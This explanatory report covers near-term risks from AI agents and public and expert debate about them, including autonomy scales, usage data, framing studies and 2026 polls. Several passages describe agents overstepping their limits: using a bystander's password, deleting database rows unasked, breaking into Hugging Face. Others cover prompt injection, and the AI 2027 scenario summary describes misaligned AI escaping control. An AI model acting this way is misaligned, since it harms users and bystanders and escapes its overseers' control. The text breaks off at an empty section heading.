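# Near-term risks from AI agents: how the public and experts discuss them

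## What an AI agent is and which risks count as near-term

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions with tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or an email account. An assistant mainly answers, drafts or advises, and a person carries out any action that follows. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the idea is older. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) traces it to 1950, when the information theorist Claude Shannon built a metal mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a broader usage in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, saying that AI researchers have for decades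 regarded every system as an agent, even very simple ones.

The word "agent" is so broad that it causes problems when companies sell "agents" to the public. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition, even among the leading developers. OpenAI emphasizes that an agent independently accomplishes tasks on the user's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes that a language model directs its own steps and use of tools. The paper also cites a study of users in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

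Toner and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and draw no line between agents and other systems. In their account, a system becomes more agentic as its goals grow more complex, as its surroundings become harder to predict, as it plans more of its own steps, and as it acts directly instead of recommending. Of these, direct action matters most for the risk of harm. When a chatbot suggests tactics to a hacker, the hacker still has to decide what to try, but a more agentic system can carry out the intrusion itself.

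### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by building ordinary software around it, which Toner and colleagues call scaffolding. The software gives the model the user's goal and a list of tools it can request. The model returns a plan and a tool request in a format the software recognises. For example, it might request a search of the inbox for messages from the airline. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then makes another request based on the result, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, gets stuck or reaches a limit the developer has set.

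AI agents do not require a new kind of model. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher at IIIT-Hyderabad, told The New Indian Express in September 2026 that a model able to write code can also write the call to a function that performs an action. The first projects to use this ability, AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023, failed far more often than they succeeded, but they showed that moving from producing text to taking action was easier than most people had assumed.

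Developers usually add memory and permissions. Memory is a set of notes that the software saves and later gives back to the model, so an agent booking a holiday can take account of a peanut allergy the user mentioned months ago. Permissions determine which accounts, files and payment methods the agent's tools can reach and which actions need a person's approval. These permissions define the agent's authorised scope, meaning the systems, data and actions it is allowed to use for the task. The limit may be a technical barrier, such as a password the agent does not have, or only a written instruction, which the agent can disobey.

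Mistakes also accumulate over the steps of the loop, unlike in a single answer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error will complete a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time. When Toner and colleagues asked an agent in 2024 to reserve a certain book at a certain library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved greatly since then, partly because they now notice and fix many of their own errors, so the calculation above is too pessimistic. But errors can still accumulate, which makes a long unattended task more likely to fail than a short one.

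Another weakness is that the agent's model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email as text, and may treat words planted in the email as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. Engineers were grading it long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. The levels of driving automation are another such scale.

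*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, February 2025) proposes five levels of AI agent. Each level gives the model a little more control over the program that surrounds it. The paper uses the scale to argue against developing fully autonomous agents.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing: its output has no effect on what the program does next | Everything |
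| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to call and with what inputs | What the available functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing, on this scale |

The scale is useful because it classifies agents by what the program does, not by how it is advertised. Its top level is less useful now that programmers' agents write and run new code all day, often under close supervision. Whether such an agent belongs there depends almost entirely on a qualification that Mitchell and colleagues add in their text, that the fully autonomous system runs its own code *beyond predefined constraints*. A coding agent inside a sealed test environment can write plenty of code but do very little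 harm, while an agent with four fixed tools, one of which makes bank transfers, sits a level lower in the table and could do far more damage.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead classify agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user operates the system and makes the decisions. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, then an approver of particular actions. At the highest level, the user is an observer with only an activity log and an off-switch. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. A program that can only call a calculator may run all day without supervision, while a very capable agent may have to ask before every click. The same model can therefore be fairly safe in one product and dangerous in another.

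### A flight refund, three ways

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and a passenger wants the fare back.

In the mildest arrangement, the passenger pastes in the booking details and the system drafts a letter, which has no effect until the passenger sends it. The letter may cite a rule that does not apply, ask for the wrong sum or invent a deadline. If the passenger doesn't spot the error, the airline turns down the claim and the passenger has lost time and perhaps money. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is correct most of the time, so even a system that drafts well carries a risk.

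If the system has access to the passenger's email account, it can find the booking by reading the inbox and send the letter once the passenger clicks "approve". It can also attach the whole family's passport scans when one ticket number would do, or write to an address that isn't the airline's. Nobody can recall the message once it is sent. The system must also recognise which actions require the passenger's approval, and Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can do this reliably. For example, a reply accepting a voucher might look routine but give up the right to cash.

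This protection depends on the user's approval, and users become less careful as they approve more actions. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their approval prompts, though the company was arguing for replacing those prompts with an automated check.

In the last arrangement, the passenger says "get my money back" and leaves the system alone, with standing access to email and a bank card. This creates new risks. The agent might misread the cancellation as covering both legs of the trip, cancel the return flight, and then book a new one on the card. Each step makes sense given the one before it, and the passenger learns of the mistake from a bank statement. A scammer might also imitate the airline and send a message asking for card details to "release" the refund. People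 fall for such messages too, but this agent reads everything that comes in and already has the card. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop could also drain the account.

An agent can also cause harm without malice, by pursuing its goal past a limit that someone assumed was obvious. For example, after an airline refuses a refund, the agent might find a travelling companion's password in an old email and file a claim through the companion's account. The companion is a bystander, meaning a person affected by an agent they neither use nor run. K. Ramarao Kanneganti, a technology executive, compared AI systems in The New Indian Express to a cleaner who may enter a house only by the front door. If the door is locked, an older system stops, while a more capable one looks for the spare key or another way in.

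The drafted letter is not always the best arrangement. It takes up the passenger's evening, and Feng and colleagues accept that a user who does not understand the material can make the result worse by stepping in. People who hand over more control also do not necessarily stop watching. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong, which can work for a programmer at a screen but is much less useful to the passenger, who has gone to bed.

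### How widely people use agents, and for how long a task

Programmers took up agents first. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls from its outside customers' systems. A later Anthropic study, covering sessions up to April 2026, found that the average Claude Code user used it for 20 hours a week. Anthropic also found that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

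Most of this activity is harmless. In the February data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved somewhere. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but in a sample of almost a million tool calls, that is roughly 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications from one company's traffic, and Anthropic could not always tell a real transaction from a simulated one.

The best-known estimates of how long a task an agent can manage come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*,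 points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on how METR analyses its data. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent runs. In January 2026 the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

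METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

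Ordinary work is messier than a test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for October 2026: agents finished 46% of internal research tasks of that length without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this kind of data as proof that the famous charts badly overstate what agents can do. He may be right, but the concern for present risks is that agents are now good enough that people leave them alone with hours of work, while at OpenAI they still need help with more than half of it.

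### Which risks count as near-term

"Near-term agent risk" is not a standard term, and any boundary around it is partly a matter of convenience. As a working definition, it can cover harms that come from what an AI system does, and not only from what it says. These harms must also require no ability far beyond those of today's agents, and humanity must be able to recover from them. The last condition excludes existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but not other serious harms, such as an agent ruining a hospital's records and causing deaths.

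If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, and the patient stops and falls ill, the harm may be far worse than anything in the refund example. It still belongs with the harms of assistants, because the patient carried out the action. If the system has access to the pharmacy account and cancels the prescription itself, the harm belongs with those of agents. The distinction is not sharp, since a patient who follows every instruction without thought is similar to a user who approves every prompt without reading it. The two cases are classified differently because an assistant's advice causes harm only if a person acts on it, while an agent's action can cause harm unless a person intervenes.

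An agent deleting a database is a clear example of a near-term risk, because the agent itself runs the command, today's agents can do it, and the harm doesn't threaten humanity's survival. It could still put a company out of business, depending on its backups. When Anthropic graded coding sessions that its safety checks had flagged in May and June 2026, it used deleted rows in a live database as its example of serious harm, and it found unrequested actions of that severity in those sessions.

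A break-in by an agent also counts as a near-term risk, though this would have been harder to decide not long ago. In 2024, Toner and colleagues placed an agent that carries out a real intrusion by itself at the far end of their scale for hacking. By September 2026, The New Indian Express was explaining how swarms of agents had hacked into other organisations. A definition tied to "today's abilities" changes as those abilities do, so it will keep expanding to include harms that were once speculative. The definition also classifies a break-in by the damage done. Calling the same break-in the first sign of a much larger disaster is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

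Autonomous weapons are the hardest case to classify. Mitchell and colleagues include such weapons, which engage targets without meaningful human control, in their survey of agentic systems. These weapons pass both tests: a drone that kills the wrong person has acted, and the risk is near-term because it needs no future technology and humanity would recover from the harm. But many of them contain no language model and have little in common with a program that works through email and bank accounts. They also raise questions about the conduct of war that a refund agent does not. It seems more honest to acknowledge that they pass the tests and set them aside as a separate subject than to change the tests to exclude them.

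Weapons also reveal a flaw in the definition, which assumes that systems with modest abilities cause only recoverable harm. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America, and that people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. If those primitive computers had had the authority to launch a response, they would have caused harm without any advanced AI, and humanity might not have recovered from it.

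## How discussion of AI divides between assistants and extinction

Public discussion of AI has tended to focus either on how well assistants draft letters, explain homework or summarise meetings, or on existential risk, above all the possibility that a future AI system could kill everyone. An agent that cancels the wrong flight or breaks into a company's servers does not fit well into either discussion, because it does more than an assistant and causes harm far short of extinction.

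### What each kind of talk covers

Most discussion of AI assistants is about how useful they are. Employers, software companies, teachers and users discuss which tasks to hand over, how far to trust the results and whether the product is worth its price. They ask for training, better tools and rules for the office or classroom. The tone in the business press can be fairly warm. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive and 32% as neutral. But *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading US dailies, found a generally cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses and current effects than in speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

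Fewer people talk about extinction, but they include some of the best-known AI researchers and the heads of several large AI companies. They worry that developers will build a system more capable than people before anyone knows how to make its goals compatible with human ones, and that nobody could then stop or correct it. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), they want global containment and research on technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

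*The Stories We Govern By* also covers critics who argue that the most urgent risks are already here and largely concern power and inequality. They raise issues such as biased hiring and credit decisions, surveillance, and the treatment of workers. Since 2023, most of the open dispute has been between these critics and people worried about extinction, while contented chatbot users have taken little part. Both sides are worried about AI but disagree about which risks should come first. Their dispute is easy to confuse with the broader split in public attention between current AI products and a possible future catastrophe.

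Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the stereotyped sides of the debate Ethics and Alignment, and criticize nearly all the vocabulary used in it. They point out that "near-term" is inaccurate for problems such as discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can imply that the people working on them are short-sighted. The objection also applies to "near-term agent risk", since agents will presumably still make mistakes such as deleting the wrong files years from now.

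### From the pause letter to the warnings of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Bristow and colleagues recount that another group of AI risk researchers objected strongly, arguing that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

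Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no account of how extinction would happen and no policy, so people who disagreed about both could easily sign it, but critics had little to examine.

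The journal Nature replied in a June 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this a false choice and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

In April 2025, two long publications set out in more detail what each side expected to happen. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario told roughly month by month. It opens in mid-2025, when companies are selling agents as personal assistants, though the agents bungle many of their errands. A fictional company then sets its coding agents to work on AI research, and each generation of systems helps build the next one faster. By late 2027, the company has a system far better at research than its staff, and evidence that the system's goals are not the ones the staff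 intended. The story has two endings. In one, the company and the US government continue for fear of falling behind China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and a small group of people keeps control.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They also doubt that anyone would give a system important powers before it had proved itself in smaller jobs, where an agent that took instructions far too literally would already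 have failed. They recommend resilience, which means preparing societies to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure, and they oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers.

The two publications differ most on whether AI systems can quickly automate AI research, and on whether improved abilities in the laboratory quickly lead to power outside it. For today's agents, the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the expectation that people will withhold access until a system has proved reliable. That may be true of hospitals and nuclear plants, but it is less true of programmers, many of whom let agents run commands they have not read. The two groups also disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed, among other things, that AI would remain a normal technology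 until systems became much more capable, and that transparency and auditing would help.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written essays about both the hopes and the fears for AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is about how powerful AI might help end disease and poverty. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about the dangers, including systems that escape control, biological weapons, dictatorship and mass unemployment. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

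By then, the mass media were covering warnings of extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and written on X that the people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone around the end of the decade. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, describes how television programmes rushed to book him. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, though he thought the chance of things going wrong was not that high. President Trump said his only worry about AI was losing to China. The columnist complained that reporters had little idea how serious the threat was, but added that they could hardly be expected to know when the industry itself did not agree. In the Irish Times, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, similarly argued that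 the coverage left readers short of answers. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public, falsely and at the industry's prompting, that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill the whole planet.

### What studies of the discussion found

Researchers who study such arguments often look for frames, which are ways of presenting a subject that suggest what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is the broadest study of frames in talk about AI. It draws on 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023, and 57 long interviews with 44 people who worked in AI. Software placed each word from the articles and posts in a mathematical space according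 to the words that usually surround it, then picked out clusters as topics. Early versions of these topics guided the interviews, 30 of which took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release.

The interviews revealed three main debates. The first, over method, is whether experts should design a system's behaviour or let abilities emerge from more data and computing power. The second, over mind, is whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third, over morality, is mostly about whether to slow development down or speed it up. Interviewees did not divide neatly into one group that talks about assistants and sees AI as a tool, and another that talks about extinction, expects abilities to emerge, sees AI as humanlike and wants to slow down. Ryan, a researcher at a leading laboratory, expected very powerful AI but warned against imagining it as a person with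 goals of its own. Raymond did see AI that way and called one chatbot an early "proto-entity", but he hoped that AI would pull humanity out of its decline.

The interviewees showed more sign of a split when they discussed right and wrong. Those who took up moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. One interviewee said he switched off completely when he heard a word like "catastrophic". Anthis and colleagues suggest that frames lose detail as they spread, sometimes with perverse results. A campaigner may say that governments must regulate because superintelligence is coming, and investors may hear only that it is coming. Their example is Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to found OpenAI. This mechanism is plausible, but the study did not measure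 it. The interviewees were also English speakers recruited through LinkedIn events, and a single researcher coded what they said.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find exactly where opposing arguments diverge. They studied interviews with scientists, technologists and others on the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They had several language models break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject, even when the two guests had never met, and identified the disagreements that did not depend on any other disagreement.

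One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could contain a disaster once it started. Across thousands of pairs, disagreements about existential risk and jobs came mainly from different views about causes and different forecasts, with forecasts playing a larger part for jobs. Forecasts mattered much less in the debate about human relationships, where values and definitions seemed to matter more, though that sample was too small to be sure.

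| Subject | Pairs compared | Pairs with contradictory conclusions | Root disagreements about causes | Root disagreements about forecasts | Root disagreements about current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% |

Only 11.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk were about values, so the dispute doesn't seem to be between people who care about humanity's future and people who don't. The column on contradictory conclusions shows that optimists and pessimists about extinction usually cannot both be right, whereas optimists and pessimists about jobs often can, because they are making claims about different things. These findings come from only one podcast, and its guests lean towards science and technology, which probably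 favours arguments about mechanisms over arguments about justice. Language models also did the sorting, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

News coverage differs by country as well as by subject. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the lesson of each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Lessons of caution were more common in North America than elsewhere, and lessons about innovation or collaboration were less common. An article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative in North America, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But among 4,000 comparison articles that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else, the North American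 figure was even higher, at 40.8%. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this more negative tone, the gap in cautionary lessons shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Much of the apparent alarm about AI in North American coverage therefore reflects the usual tone of news there. However, the two models' results agreed only moderately on which lessons were most common, and the collection ends two years before the warnings of September 2026.

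### Are there only two poles?

The two poles of assistants and extinction don't cover everything people think about AI. Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues identified four narratives in an article in Nature Human Behaviour, which Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises. The first is that AI systems could escape human control and possibly cause extinction. The second, effective accelerationism, is that AI will solve global problems with minimal risk, so development should go faster. The third puts current harms first, including deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access to the technology. The fourth is a balanced narrative in which governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together. The team also found that 46% of articles on generative AI were negative, but a negative article may be about a fake video or a lost job rather than extinction.

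Discussion of AI was already varied before chatbots. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites work from 2020 that found inequality, surveillance and bias increasingly prominent in news stories that still promoted technical progress. Anthis and colleagues' list of topics from their articles and posts includes job replacement, misinformation, killer robots, the Hollywood writers' and actors' strike, and existential risk. Data centres have since become a political issue too. A Plebe's Site's *Mishmash* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that grouped surveillance cameras, data centres, fears for jobs and the break-in by OpenAI's agents as causes of the public's unease. The blogger complained that protests against the cameras and data centres aren't really about AI, because the first are about government surveillance and the second about paying more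 for water and electricity. He has a point, but residents who oppose a data centre because of their bills are still opposing something the AI industry wants to build.

Many people also hold views from both sides. Bristow and colleagues list views that the supposed camps share, including distrust of technology companies' commitment to ethics, concern about competitive pressure and support for many of the same regulations. Both also worry about the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. The divide doesn't follow party lines either, since some people on the left and some on the right take uncontrollable AI seriously. Bode, whom a two-camp scheme would class as unworried, calls the extinction coverage gibberish but warns in the same article that the rushed adoption of half-finished AI has many potentially fatal outcomes at scale.

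The objection is right about people, but discussion can still divide between assistants and extinction, because a list of four narratives doesn't show how much attention each receives. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* reports that Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, has described a cycle in which coverage of a new technology first splits into utopian and dystopian stories and becomes more nuanced only after some months. In AI, new models arrive so often that the cycle keeps restarting. In the same article, Marisa Porto, a specialist in local news, says coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and what it cost. Harms that are less than apocalyptic and don't coincide with a launch depend heavily on that kind of reporting for attention.

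### Whether agents were missing, and when that changed

Agents were always part of the discussion of extinction, but they were nearly all future ones. According to Bristow and colleagues, the likelihood of out-of-control agents is arguably one of the root disagreements between Ethics and Alignment. Alignment researchers expected that someone would eventually build autonomous agents that people could not control, while Ethics researchers thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Even *AI 2027*, which begins with ordinary, clumsy agents, presents them mainly as the first step towards much more powerful ones.

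Critics of extinction talk often paid little attention to agents of any kind. Alignment researchers complained that these critics dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering that the models could become the basis of autonomous agents. Language models have since become the basis of agents, so the complaint has held up on this point, though this doesn't settle the debate about extinction.

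The machines the public knew that act on their own were mostly self-driving cars and household robots such as vacuum cleaners. Self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners both form topics in the material that Anthis and colleagues collected, as do virtual assistants. None of the topics they chose to publish is about software agents, although their search terms included "artificial agent" and "bot". Their newspaper articles end in June 2024, when it was still mostly programmers who discussed agents built on language models. In 2021 one interviewee, Raymond, came close to describing the risk from software agents. He said that he had connections to enough systems to do great damage if he were evil and creative, that better tools were making this worse, and that people needed an AI clever enough to refuse.

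AI agents became more widely known between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) notes that its previous edition predicted the emergence of "agentic AI", and forecasts real effects in 2026. Three-quarters of its respondents thought agentic tools would have a large or very large impact. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, drew wide press attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), an analysis of Moltbook posts, classified 32,759 of them, nearly 31%, under consciousness and agents' identity. Posts like these raise the old question of whether a machine has a mind, and distract from the more practical question of which accounts an agent can access.

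In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the actions of existing agents became front-page news. Within about two months, much of the coverage had turned to extinction. Some reporters still described harms between a wrongly cancelled flight and extinction. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that Formosa Deportiva reproduces, wrote of catastrophes such as cyberattacks that bring down power grids or financial systems. The article presents these as scenarios, not as things agents have done.

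This chronology rests on dates and examples because searches in October 2026 found no study that measures how much coverage AI agents receive. The study with the closest title, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, analyses 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. It uses "agentic" framing to mean language that credits a system with a humanlike mind, such as a report that a chatbot "believes" something. It finds that such language is present but not dominant, and depends more on the outlet than on the region. An article about an agent emptying a bank account could contain none of this language. Showing that the press neglected agents would require counting the stories about what agents do, separating actual damage from predicted damage, and following both counts through the summer of 2026.

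## What the public fears, and whether talk of extinction displaces nearer concerns

Several American pollsters asked about AI in September and October 2026, two to three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and while warnings of extinction were in the news. They asked about extinction and some of the harms short of it, and one asked about agents by name.

### The polls of autumn 2026

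ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos covered the longest list of risks in their poll of 2,545 adults, run from October 9 to 13. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of rising economic inequality. Human extinction came last, at 33%.

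In the same poll, only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, and about as many saw a high risk of it ending humanity. These two subjects dominate discussion of AI, yet roughly twice as many people saw a high risk of AI breaking into computers or taking jobs. The comparison is rough because "high risk" can mean that something is likely or that it would be terrible, and respondents didn't have to say which they meant. Someone might call a one in fifty chance of extinction a high risk, but probably not a one in fifty chance of a break-in.

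Majorities in every partisan and age group called hacking a high risk, but Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say the same of extinction (40% vs. 24%) and inequality (66% vs. 36%).

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, was the only one of the autumn polls that had people compare agents with something else. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to a summary by the Lebanese news site Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

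The 33% is only the share of Americans who put agents ahead of human misuse, not the share who worry about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using them to harm others. The order matches Quinnipiac's, but CBS let respondents report both worries, and most did.

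The other two large polls were less specific about the harm. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults over four days ending on September 20, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. "Serious harm" could mean anything from unemployment to extinction. The share who thought AI was already having a negative effect on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, but the margin of error was three points, so there may have been no real increase.

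The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the AP report carried by Boston 25 News. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody.

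### Why the figures for extinction run from 27% to 73%

Polls taken within a year of one another differ widely on how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. In Politico's poll, carried out by the London firm Public First, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 53% in Yahoo's poll thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Quinnipiac's figure was 73%.

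| Source | Dates and sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May 29 to June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Pulse of NH | October 9 to 13, 2026; 2,545 adults | There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Blaze | September 13 to 15, 2026; 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant | 37% |
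| Android Central | October 23 to 27, 2025; 1,770 adults | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24 to 27, 2026; 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Most of this spread probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about concern, not likelihood, and its question included both "could" and "potentially". A person who thinks the danger is remote can still be somewhat concerned about it, and 35% chose that answer, compared with 38% who were very concerned. The Politico result depends on which answers are counted. It is 17% for those who are nearly certain, 37% when those who see significant risks are added, and 63% when those who see moderate risks are also added. The Blaze's report that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out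 humanity relies on the 63% figure.

People also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% called both outcomes likely. They may have meant only that each was possible, since "somewhat likely" is a weak phrase. But the overlap suggests that many people have no settled forecast and respond to whatever statement the pollster presents.

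For these reasons the table can't show a trend. The lowest figure comes from before the break-in at Hugging Face and the highest from after it, but the second highest is from the autumn of 2025, when few people had heard of agents escaping. Comparing answers within a single poll is more useful, because the same people answered questions of the same form. In the ABC poll, extinction came well behind hacking and jobs.

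### What people would let AI do unsupervised

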